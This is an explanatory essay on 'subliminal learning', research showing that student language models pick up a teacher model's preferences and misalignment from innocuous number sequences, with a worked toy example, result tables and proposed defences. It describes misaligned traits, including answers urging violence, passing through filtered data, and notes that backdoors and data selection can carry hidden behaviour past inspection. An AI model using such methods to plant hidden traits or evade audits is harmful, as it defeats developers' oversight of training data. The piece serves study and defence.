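The Italian news report *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (MeteoWeb, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student named the owl in over 60 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent without this training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also appeared when teachers wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

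Cloud's team also used misaligned teachers, which were prone to harmful answers. Students that learned from these teachers' numbers gave harmful answers too, some of them calling for violence or crime, even though a filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The title of Hughes's article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, comes from one of these answers.

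Two controls narrow down the cause. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud's team shuffled the teacher's numbers among all its replies, which kept every number but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model. The signal therefore lay mostly in which numbers appeared together and in what order, so a list of suspicious numbers would not have caught it. Cloud's team also tried students that had started as a different model from the teacher. According to Nature Asia, a trait passed mainly when both had started as the same model.

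### Why a shared start matters

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher takes one training step from a starting model towards any goal, and a student takes one step from the same starting model towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. If the steps are small enough, the student's step cannot move it further from the teacher's goal and normally moves it closer, even when the inputs have nothing to do with that goal.

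A model with only two adjustable numbers, or parameters, shows why. Call them *a* and *b*, and let both start at 0. The model has two outputs:

number score = 2a − b

owl score = a + b

The teacher trains to raise its owl score. Raising either parameter by 1 raises that score by 1, so a step of size 0.1 moves both parameters to 0.1. This raises the owl score to 0.2 and also raises the number score to 0.1, because both scores use the same parameters.

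The student starts with both parameters at 0, and its only training signal is that the teacher's number score is 0.1 higher than its own. Training changes each parameter by the step size times this gap times the parameter's effect on the number score. With a step size of 0.1, *a* changes by 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02 and *b* by 0.1 × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01.

| | a | b | Number score | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
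| Shared start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher after its step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Student after one step | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Student once its number score matches | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Student with different connections, after one step | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The student moved *b* the wrong way, yet its owl score still rose. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the general reason, which in this example reduces to:

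change in student's owl score = student's step size × teacher's step size × overlap²

The overlap measures how much the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. Here it is (2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 1, so the student's owl score rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.01. The overlap is squared because it determines both how much training on owls shifts the teacher's number score and how much matching that score shifts the student's owl score. If the overlap were negative, the teacher's number score would fall, but matching the lower score would still raise the student's owl score. If it were zero, the student's owl score would not change.

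In the last row of the table, the student's number score is b − 2a. Its overlap is −1 and the teacher's is 1, so their product is negative and the student moves away from owls. In a real network, a parameter's effect depends on the values of all the others, so models with different starting parameters have different overlaps and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem assumes identical starting parameters, a single small step by each model, and a student that learns by gradually reducing its mismatch with the teacher. It doesn't give the size of the resulting change, only its direction. In the example, a student that matched the number score perfectly would acquire only a tenth of the teacher's preference for owls. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the main experiment, because the teacher's preference there came from an instruction that left its parameters unchanged.

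### Many small steps

Real training takes thousands of steps, and an effect that holds for one step might cancel out over many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It had one output for each digit and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on the digits. The student started with the same parameters but trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs.

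The student never trained on a digit, but it recognized 55 per cent of them on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On 78 per cent of training steps, the change that improved its match with the spare outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, although the two directions were nearly at right angles. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this network, then, a tiny but persistent overlap between the two directions caused the transfer.

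Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the effect weakens when the teacher moves too far from the shared starting model. In a more restricted test, a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student matched only the teacher's outputs for digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, while a small, simpler network passed on about 41 per cent. Sharing a starting model is therefore not always enough, because the outputs the student copies may contain too little information about what changed in the teacher.

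For language models, Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers teachers with a system prompt. At each point in a text, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts this list in a consistent direction. Adding the same shift by hand, which is called steering, can make an ordinary model express the preference. They found that fine-tuning a student on the number sequences the teacher generated produced a shift in a similar direction.

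To test whether this shift mattered, they cancelled it while the teacher was writing its numbers, and almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they removed the instruction and added the shift by hand, the preference passed again. The explanation also predicts when the preference will not pass. For four of the sixteen animals they tried on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), steering did not change which animal the model named as its favourite, and the students did not acquire the preference either.

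### How similar must the models be?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with Qwen and Google's Gemma but not with Llama 3.1, and they regard it as fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues disagree that LoRA is necessary, since they found transfer after training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Both results may be right for the models tested.

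Tang and colleagues also tested what a teacher and student need to share. They used versions of Pythia that started from the same or different random parameters and were trained on the same text in the same or a different order. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise among those students.

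| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same finished model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a preference can pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language in general. The theorem allows such transfers, because it guarantees an effect when models share a starting point but doesn't rule one out otherwise. For example, if the other student's number score had been 3a − b, its owl score would have risen.

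A student can also learn from the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain far more information than the one token the teacher chooses. With this kind of training, teacher-student pairs that started from the same model had no consistent advantage. The importance of a shared starting model therefore depends partly on how much information the student gets about the teacher's predictions.

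### A preference or a word?

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) objects to earlier studies of preferences on the grounds that a student model may name the owl more often without having come to like owls.

The teachers in those studies all favoured the thing being tested, such as owls, so a student might have acquired the teacher's preference or just a tendency to mention owls. Using a teacher that disliked owls would help to distinguish these possibilities, because its student should avoid owls if it had acquired the teacher's attitude, and name them more often if it had only learned to mention them. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, add that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same.

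The harmful answers are harder to explain as the overuse of a single word, since they include advice and opinions on many subjects. But they are evidence only of the values a model expresses, not of its conduct or inner aims.

The preference also depends on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt, which gives the model's name. With the same prompt after training, the student's answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves 50 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent before training. The figure was 13 per cent with an empty prompt and 20 per cent with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The preference persisted without the teacher and extended beyond numbers, but it largely disappeared when the model's name was removed or changed, which suggests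 that the student had not acquired much of a general preference for wolves.

### Imitation without a demonstration

The owl experiment shows that a trait can pass through imitation without being demonstrated. Bandura and McDonald's children heard a woman judge before they adopted her way of judging, but the student model acquires the teacher's preference by copying numbers that contain no visible example of it. Grusec and Goodnow's two steps, understanding a message and accepting it, have no counterpart here because the student receives no message that it could understand or reject.

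A comparable effect seems unlikely in children. A girl who copied out her aunt's telephone numbers would probably not develop her aunt's love of owls, and she and her aunt do not start with identical brains. The childhood analogy therefore omits one way machines can influence one another.

The numbers contain evidence of the preference, but only a similar network can use it. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model towards a trait helped it to predict numbers written by a copy of itself with that trait, but did not reliably help with another model's numbers. Suppose the owl-loving version of a model is, on average, 1 per cent more likely than the ordinary version to write each number. It is then 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times as likely to write a sequence of a thousand such numbers. Training on them will tend to make the student more like the owl-loving version, much as training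 on insecure code can make a model more malicious. But a person can't tell from the numbers what kind of character would write them, as they can with insecure code.

The link between owls and numbers may be an accident of how a particular network developed.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this view. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer, as expected if the signal travels through chance connections rather than hidden meaning in the numbers.

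### Checking training data by reading it

Someone who read every list in the owl experiment would have found nothing to remove. Filters for words, or for numbers with bad associations, catch only known signs of a problem. A developer therefore also needs to know which model wrote the data, how that model behaves, and whether it and the student started from the same model.

A student model can pick up a teacher's misalignment without training on any text the teacher wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, had students write their own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher only scored each token. Misalignment passed to the students more strongly than when they trained on the teacher's written answers. They conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment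 as well as the content of the data. Training with an aligned teacher, or on good examples of almost any single kind of task, reversed the change.

Knowing the author of the training data may not be enough either. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed which animal models named as their favourite, without using a teacher model. They generated random numbers, calculated which ones would push a model away from answering "elephant", and did not train on those. Training on the remaining numbers made the model more likely to answer "elephant". The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked best differed between models, but it means that choosing which harmless data to use can also carry a preference.

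Several groups have proposed ways to block the transfer during training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) propose liminal training, which penalizes a student for moving away from its original behaviour, heavily at first and then less and less. The table gives average changes, in percentage points, for five models.

| Training | Naming the animal, after number lists | Naming the animal, after maths reasoning | Maths accuracy |
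|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +3.0 | +3.3 | +23.0 |
| Liminal training | +0.2 | +0.9 | +22.2 |

Liminal training worked more consistently as a defence than rewording the prompts or freezing some of the network's layers. But it only slowed the transfer in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, and the student still recognized 49 per cent of digits. Kitkana and Arora suggest that a defence may have to remove the part of each training step that carries the trait, which requires knowing what the trait is.

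*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) limits how far a student model can move in the direction of a particular trait. This cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of performance on the main task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes STIFLE, a method that can be used without knowing the trait in advance. STIFLE assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, and its developers tested it on only one model.

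That assumption could fail for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that audits can reliably detect and repair some traits tied to particular words. Conditional behaviour deeper in the network remains a risk, so the paper recommends tracking where models and data come from.
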